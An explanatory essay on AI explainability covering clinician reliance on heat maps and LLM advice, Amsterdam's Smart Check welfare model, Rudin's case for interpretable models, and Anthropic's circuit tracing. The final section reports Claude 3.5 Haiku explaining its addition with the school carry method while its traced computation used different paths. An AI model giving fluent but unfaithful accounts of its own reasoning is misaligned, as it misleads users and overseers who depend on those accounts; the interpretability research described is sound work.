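With the maps, clinicians recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy they lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be chance. The interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the study can't rule out that maps restore much of the lost accuracy. But the conditions favoured the maps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations with obvious faults and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians more often diagnosing illnesses the patients did not have (lower specificity).

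The heat maps looked different when the model was wrong, but the clinicians mostly failed to act on the difference. Jabbour says a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees bones highlighted in yellow may think the model has made a mistake or that it is using a real pattern the clinician doesn't know about.

The participants answered a web survey, were younger than average, and treated patients rather than reading X-rays. Radiologists might have done better, but expertise only partly protects against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility. When a suggestion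 was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

### How a heat map is made

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a feature attribution for an image, with regions of the picture in place of arrears and address. The simplest kind measures how much the model's score for a diagnosis would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

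heat of a pixel = size of (change in score ÷ small change in that pixel)

Software can calculate this slope for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The result is usually a speckled picture that is hard to read, so medical researchers often prefer Grad-CAM, which works on larger regions. An image network's later layers contain a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture a certain learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight, the average slope of the score with respect to that pattern's grid. It then combines the grids:

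heat of a region = sum over patterns of (weight of the pattern × its strength in that region), with negative totals set to zero

Finally, the software stretches the coarse result over the X-ray and colours it. In an invented example, two models have learned the same two patterns, a cloudy texture and a bone edge, and process the same X-ray. The sound model gives texture a weight of 0.5 and bone 0.1, while the age-biased model gives them 0 and 0.8.

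| Region | Cloudy texture | Bone edge | Heat, sound model | Heat, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left lung | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Collarbone | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Spine | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A clinician would see only the colours for one of the last two columns. She could see which parts of the image the model used, but not what it inferred from them. If the collarbone were bright, for example, she couldn't tell that the model was using it to estimate age. The example names the patterns for convenience, but a real network's patterns have no labels.

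The map would have been more misleading if the biased model had estimated age from the lungs, because it would have highlighted the lungs just as a good pneumonia model's map does. A highlight in the right place is therefore only weak reassurance, though one in the wrong place is a reason for suspicion. The colours can also mislead, because software commonly rescales them so that the hottest region is always bright, which makes the map for an uncertain prediction as vivid as the map for a confident one.

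*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so its heat maps should have changed greatly. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. But Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, gave nearly the same picture after the higher layers were scrambled. It was behaving much like an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any photograph without using the model. A viewer would probably still find such a map persuasive, because it neatly outlines the organ. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, and Grad-CAM's pass didn't make it useful to clinicians.

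Heat maps have worked better for people who are looking for faults and have time to examine many cases. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how DeGrave and colleagues, using saliency maps and other methods, found that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the films. It also describes a model of deaths in intensive care for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. An investigator can compare hundreds of explanations and then test a suspicion on another hospital's data, while a clinician on a ward has only the map for the patient being treated.

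### Explanations in sentences

Doctors increasingly consult language models, which can explain a diagnosis in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation, although the interval for the second difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

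Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this limited support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. The gap was wider when the diagnosis was right, which radiologists followed in 91–94% of cases with the reasoning and 81–90% without. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%).

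An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. This restriction also removed many of the cases where advice could matter most. The ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists followed its incorrect first choice in 63–80% of cases, perhaps because five named possibilities made the list seem complete.

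A trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 22 doctors who could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations scored 84.9% on average. Another 22, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases, averaged 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm from these errors, but the training clearly didn't prevent it.

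Researchers had more success in 2026 with a simpler aid. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training considered six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). A doctor can use a red light without following any reasoning, provided it tends to appear when the advice is wrong. The light may flag planted errors more reliably than natural ones, since models that share a misconception would all approve the same mistake.

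These experiments contain far more errors than a good system would make, and the doctors know that no patient will be harmed. There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial published in January 2026, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessment wholesale. It doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

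### Do explanations improve reliance?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked beyond medicine and pooled experiments from 27 articles. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who received only the predictions by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions. The gain from adding explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example did not differ significantly.

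Explanations may make people more accurate without helping them judge advice better. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and people follow it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They get 64 decisions right by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 68. If explanations merely lead them to follow it 90% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, they get 72 and 2, for a total of 74. Accuracy rises by six points, but people are no better at recognising errors and reject half as many of them.

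*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment, found a similar result. Explanations raised the share of decisions with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Studies that include only correct AI advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one such study, and it acknowledges the limitation.

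One possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which the mere presence of explanations increased overreliance, and people given wrong predictions did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a February 2026 review, offers more encouraging evidence. It reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they sometimes increased acceptance of wrong advice. Clinicians often could not tell correct from incorrect recommendations. Explanations may therefore do more to calibrate trust in a system as a whole than in any single answer.

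Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with an AI's help, a design that *WebXAII* (2025) later reproduced as representative of the field. On hard mazes, showing the AI's route reduced overreliance. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall.

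*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. However, its explanations named the features behind an answer, and judging whether those features support the answer takes much of the knowledge needed to decide without help. Heat maps usually have the same weakness. Clinicians can see at a glance that a bright area lies outside the lungs, but they have to read the X-ray to decide whether a bright area inside them indicates pneumonia.

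Giving people the underlying evidence may also help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the evidence reported relying on it less. The correlations were small, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

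*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled studies of people working with AI and found that the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no clear difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that in only 10 were any participants told the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but not this feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by an estimated 0.30, though the interval included zero.

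Feedback could plausibly make explanations useful, because someone who learns that predictions based on bright collarbones keep turning out wrong will come to distrust them. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results. Hospitals are also poor places to learn this way, since a clinician may find out the true diagnosis weeks later or never.

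### The patient's choice between accuracy and explanation

The patient sees neither the model nor the heat map, but has to decide whether to accept the judgment of a clinician who may not notice when the model is wrong. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in England in 2019, in which 36 members of the public spent five days hearing from experts and deliberating about four uses of AI. The jurors favoured accuracy over explainability for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to recipients. For screening job applicants and deciding who in the criminal justice system should be offered rehabilitation, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations could help people improve their prospects and help others find bias.

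The jurors' distinction makes sense because a rejected applicant can act on a reason, as the refused phone customer could have, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. Larger surveys found similar preferences. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted interpretable AI most when stakes were high and resources scarce, but these were also the conditions in which they put accuracy first when they had to choose.

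The philosopher Alex London had argued for this preference in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without agreeing on why it helps. They have also adopted treatments because of convincing theories about the body and later found them useless or harmful. London argues that if causal knowledge is this unreliable, patients are safer with a system that has proved accurate in careful tests than with a less accurate one whose decisions can be explained. Insisting on explanations could delay systems that would save lives.

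Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise the replies. Christian Herzog argues that accuracy alone can't justify trust, which also requires reasons and someone who can be held to account. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations to state causal hypotheses that scientists can test and refute. Critics also dispute that people must choose between accuracy and interpretability, since some interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones. If the critics are right, jurors and survey respondents weighed a sacrifice that may often be unnecessary.

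The 2023 experiment mostly supports London's argument as it applies to clinicians treating patients. Heat maps that plainly showed the model's bias did not reliably protect patients, whereas testing the model on people over 80 without pneumonia would have revealed the bias before the model was used on patients. But an inadequate test can make a flawed model look accurate. A COVID-19 model that relies on markers particular to one hospital's X-rays can score well there and fail elsewhere, and investigators may need explanations to find out why. London's argument is therefore stronger against requiring explanations for every clinician than against requiring them for the people who test the model.

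Patients may be content to let others judge a diagnostic model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes both the claim that patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it and the reply that trust does not transfer so easily. The reply has some force, because the doctor usually can't inspect the model either.

In April 2026 the European Society for Organ Transplantation took a position close to London's. Its paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* holds that trust should rest on performance, and usefully also asks developers to report results for clinically relevant subgroups, including those that training data often underrepresent. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a subgroup. If a model is right for 95% of patients under 80 and 40% of those aged 80 or over, and one patient in ten is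 in the older group, its overall accuracy is 89.5%. An 82-year-old patient needs to know the 40% figure, but she can learn it only if somebody has measured it and her doctor knows to ask for it.

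## Amsterdam's interpretable model for screening welfare claims

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city chose a model that its staff could read directly, instead of adding heat maps or Shapley values to an opaque one. Officials also left out inputs likely to cause discrimination, tested the model for bias and asked welfare claimants for advice. The city dropped the model after a trial on real applicants because officials couldn't be sure that it didn't discriminate.

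Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or their children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained Smart Check from the city and describe this history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

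A caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, and applicants may wait longer for money they need. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it aimed to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

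Smart Check would replace only the caseworker's first review of an application. If it flagged one, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate, and a third would decide. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. It also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

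### Reading a score from its curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model developed at Microsoft. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first version and described it as a "glassbox" that can be as accurate as many opaque models. It calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

total = baseline + f₁(first input) + f₂(second input) + … + any chosen pairs, such as f₁₂(first input, second input)

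score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Each *f* is a curve that the software learns from past cases, and the second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) describes the training. The software fits a very small decision tree to one input at a time, makes a slight correction with each tree, and cycles through the inputs many times. The trees for an input add up to its curve. Because each correction is so slight, the order of the inputs hardly matters.

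Here is an invented applicant with three inputs:

| Input | Her value | Contribution, read from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −0.3 |
| Assets | €3,000 | +0.1 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.7 |
| Earlier benefit claim | Yes | −0.2 |
| **Total** | | **+0.3** |

Her score is 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so she would face a check. If the curve gives +0.2 for two addresses, one address fewer would bring her total to −0.2 and her score to 0.45. Smart Check would then not flag her application.

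These contributions are exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out. Calculating them doesn't require averaging over different orders or picking a reference applicant, as it did for the refused phone contract. But without pairs, three addresses add 0.7 to everyone's total, whatever else is true of them. Suppose the developer lets the model learn that several addresses matter less for people who have claimed before, and the pair contributes −0.1. Her total falls to 0.2 and her score to 0.55, so she isn't checked, because of a term that appears on neither input's own curve.

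A reader can manage one such pair, but with dozens the charts are no longer simple. Shree Charran R (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that these models can pick up spurious pairs or let one input dominate all the pairs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with quite different curves can predict about equally well, so the developer's choice among them partly determines what the charts show.

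The charts are also exact only about the model, not about the people it screens. The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The address curve would rise in the same way whether people with several addresses made more mistakes or investigators were quicker to find fault with them.

### What the bias tests found

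Since nationality was not an input, there was no nationality curve for anyone to inspect. The city looked for bias by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants, and analysts compared the errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model:

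| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every other measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share is the proportion of applicants flagged (first row) multiplied by the proportion of flags that were wrong (second row). A model that still flags non-Dutch applicants more often can equalise this share only if its flags on Dutch applicants are wrong more often.

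The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities was larger, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest it did the opposite. This nearly closed the gap, but the difference between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

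The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few authorities do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

None of these tests needed a readable model, since an analyst can compare errors across groups knowing only whom the model flagged and who should have been flagged. The curves help show where a gap comes from. Because the inputs' contributions add up to the total, an analyst can divide the difference between two groups' average totals exactly among the inputs and see which ones are proxies for nationality. With an opaque model, she would have to estimate each input's share using methods that may give different answers.

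### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. An internal test had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy, but the model didn't repeat it in this trial. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

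The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports more favourably that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published counts supplied by the city, while the city's summary contains no figures. But the city may be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of 800, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in seven.

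Lighthouse Reports attributes much of the over-flagging to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was also the true rate and the training cases were otherwise typical, an applicant who scored 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation:

odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, or about 9%

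Someone reading the curves would not notice that the baseline was far too high, because every curve could still be right. She would need to know where the training cases came from to catch the error. The city could have fixed the error by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in late November 2023. He said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

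### Rudin's case for readable models

Amsterdam's choice of model followed the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should build a model that people can understand instead of explaining one that they can't. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a reader can't tell whether hers is one of them.

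Her other main claim is that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age or debts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made at most a 1% difference on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by understanding the results and correcting the data.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS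 ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate the best interpretable model was. This seems a modest requirement for companies selling software to courts or welfare offices, and it would at least make them try to build an interpretable model.

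She concedes the objection that companies make money from secrecy, and sees regulation as the only remedy. She also concedes that readable models take more work and skill, but thinks this effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do. She answers the worry that people will game a published model by arguing that a good model rewards real improvement, as when someone raises their credit score by becoming more creditworthy. This answer works less well for fraud detection, where a dishonest applicant might change the information the model uses without becoming more entitled to benefits.

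Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad, because an explanation can be incomplete and still true. "You would have been accepted without the arrears" may be exactly right about an opaque model, since anyone with access can change that input and check the result. Rudin answers that such statements don't help a judge or doctor who needs to weigh something outside the data. That is a good reason to want more than a counterfactual, but it doesn't make the counterfactual false. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data. She thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

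Smart Check's failure is weak evidence against her argument. Its data were the kind her argument covers, and nobody has shown that an opaque model would have done better with the same labels and threshold. But she also assumes that people who can read a model will use it more wisely, and experiments have found little support for this.

### Do people make better use of a model they can read?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw its workings, a short sum such as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Everyone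 saw the same apartments and, for all but one of them, the same predictions.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the workings of the two-input model understood it well enough to be clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs, although everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so anyone who measured trust only with a questionnaire would have concluded that showing the model's workings had succeeded.

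The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is absurd for a one-bedroom home. People who could see the model's calculation, including the price it put on each bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

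The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings did no worse than the others at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who didn't get the message were again worse at correcting the model when they could see its workings, but for those who did, seeing the workings made essentially no difference. The warning helped people more than the formula did, much as the traffic light helped doctors judge a chatbot's advice.

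In the first two experiments, the model with eight visible inputs produced the worst results, and Smart Check had 15 inputs. However, the participants were laypeople paid a few dollars to price apartments with one simple model. A fraud investigator who sees the same charts every day might learn to use them. The researchers, unlike their participants, did benefit from a readable model. They saw its high price per bathroom, realised where it would go wrong, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that weakness. This would have taken much more work with an opaque model. Like heat maps, readable models may therefore help investigators more than everyday users.

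Later research has mostly found small or mixed effects. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from an additive model much like Amsterdam's. The researchers varied whether people saw the model's curves and, separately, whether they could adjust its predictions. Seeing the curves made people only slightly more willing to use the model, and the difference could have been due to chance. Being allowed to change a prediction by up to 50 bikes made them significantly more willing. The experiment measured acceptance more than judgment, but it suggests people care about having some control at least as much as about seeing how a model works. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results on trust and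 performance were often inconsistent. It also describes a study of 36 people with varied expertise in which only the machine-learning experts came to understand a system's learning process better.

### Understanding is not consent

The people Smart Check would score had a different objection. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 about the model's data, inputs and bias tests. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

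Some of its objections were to the design, such as treating a person's year of birth as a risk factor. But it also thought the whole exercise disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and the city would process everyone's personal data to find them. Suppose a model caught 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag 24 who had committed fraud and about 49 who hadn't. The city could answer that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and that its caseworkers already sent many innocent people to investigators.

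The city reduced the number of inputs and removed age, which is why Openresearch.amsterdam describes the council's role as crucial. The council did influence how the city built the model, but it had no power over whether the city used the model. Elected councillors had little more power, because officials informed them only in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was telling them about the system rather than asking them.

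Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, shared the claimants' view. He argued that correcting bias against migrants as a group could leave bias against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that nobody could test every combination. He also questioned whether the city should judge people by data about others' past behaviour at all, and suggested that it build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

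An interpretable model can't settle this disagreement. A claimant could understand every curve and still object to being scored, just as someone can understand a search warrant and still object to the police having it. Governments don't normally ask permission to check benefit claims, and a welfare office could hardly let each applicant opt out, so it is more important for elected councillors to decide before a pilot begins. Extra safeguards may not be enough to win claimants over. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

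Applicants also got much less from the model's openness than analysts did. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data that Smart Check used, such as housing, income and assets, but includes none of the model's curves. The city promised that the model would show which data led to a flag, and it trained employees to use this information, but the entry mentions no version for applicants. If the invented applicant with three addresses had received her four numbers, she could at least have checked whether the city had her addresses right. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still includes the city's conclusion from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

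Even so, Amsterdam was far more open than most authorities. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city supplied them immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned the totals, including those that made the model look bad. It also abandoned the model when it couldn't show that it was fair, but it has never held its caseworkers to that standard. They have gone back to screening applications by hand, although the city's analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet says her group had always considered that process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

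## A language model's explanation of its own arithmetic

Nobody can read a chatbot's calculation from 15 curves, as Amsterdam's staff could with Smart Check, but anyone can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer and get a fluent reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared one such reply with what they could trace inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace showed a different method.

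### Two routes to 95

The school method for adding 36 and 59 starts with the ones. Six and 9 make 15, so the pupil writes down 5 and carries 1. The tens are then 3, 5 and the carried 1, which make 9, so the answer is 95. The order matters because the tens depend on the carried 1, and a pupil who forgets it gets 85.

In the traced calculation, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, going from "about 36" and "about 60" to "about 92". The other finds the last digit, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5", using a table of one-digit sums that the model has in effect memorised, as many people have. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. If we simplify by treating the estimate as an exact number, this method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. *Circuit Tracing*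 (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, also identifies a third path of middling precision.

| | What the model wrote | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | A stored rule that these endings give a 5 |
| Carrying | Carry the 1 | No such step |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate that the sum is near 92 |
| Answer | 95 | 95, which fits both the ending and the estimate |

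So the model's account is roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the rest. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants the sum, but it could mislead someone who wants to know where the model might make mistakes. If the model's estimate came out too high, it would answer 105, and the school method gives no reason to expect that error. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, the model gave a justification for 95 rather than a rationale.

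The researchers also traced the version of the question that came before the explanation and found the same paths, so the model had not simply switched methods for the conversation. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, in ways that did not require the explanation to match the calculation. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until its predictions improved. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which people wrote about how people add.

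### How the researchers traced the paths

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and artificial neurons process the information at each token. These neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

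Anthropic's team therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons' output using 30 million simpler units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The training minimised a sum of two penalties:

total penalty = (neurons' output − imitation)², summed over layers + λ × cost of active features

The first term favours accuracy, the second favours simplicity, and λ sets the balance between them. In the finished version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, each token activated about 235 features on average, and the imitation still had a normalised error of 21.7%.

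Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. For arithmetic, they could also run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This stricter check exposed numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They expect their labels to be less accurate for fuzzier concepts, such as shades of refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

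The researchers replace the model's neurons with features and call the result a replacement model. It often diverges from the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention patterns and add correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

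From this they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features drove which others. Each arrow has a strength:

strength of arrow from A to B = activity of A × weight from A to B

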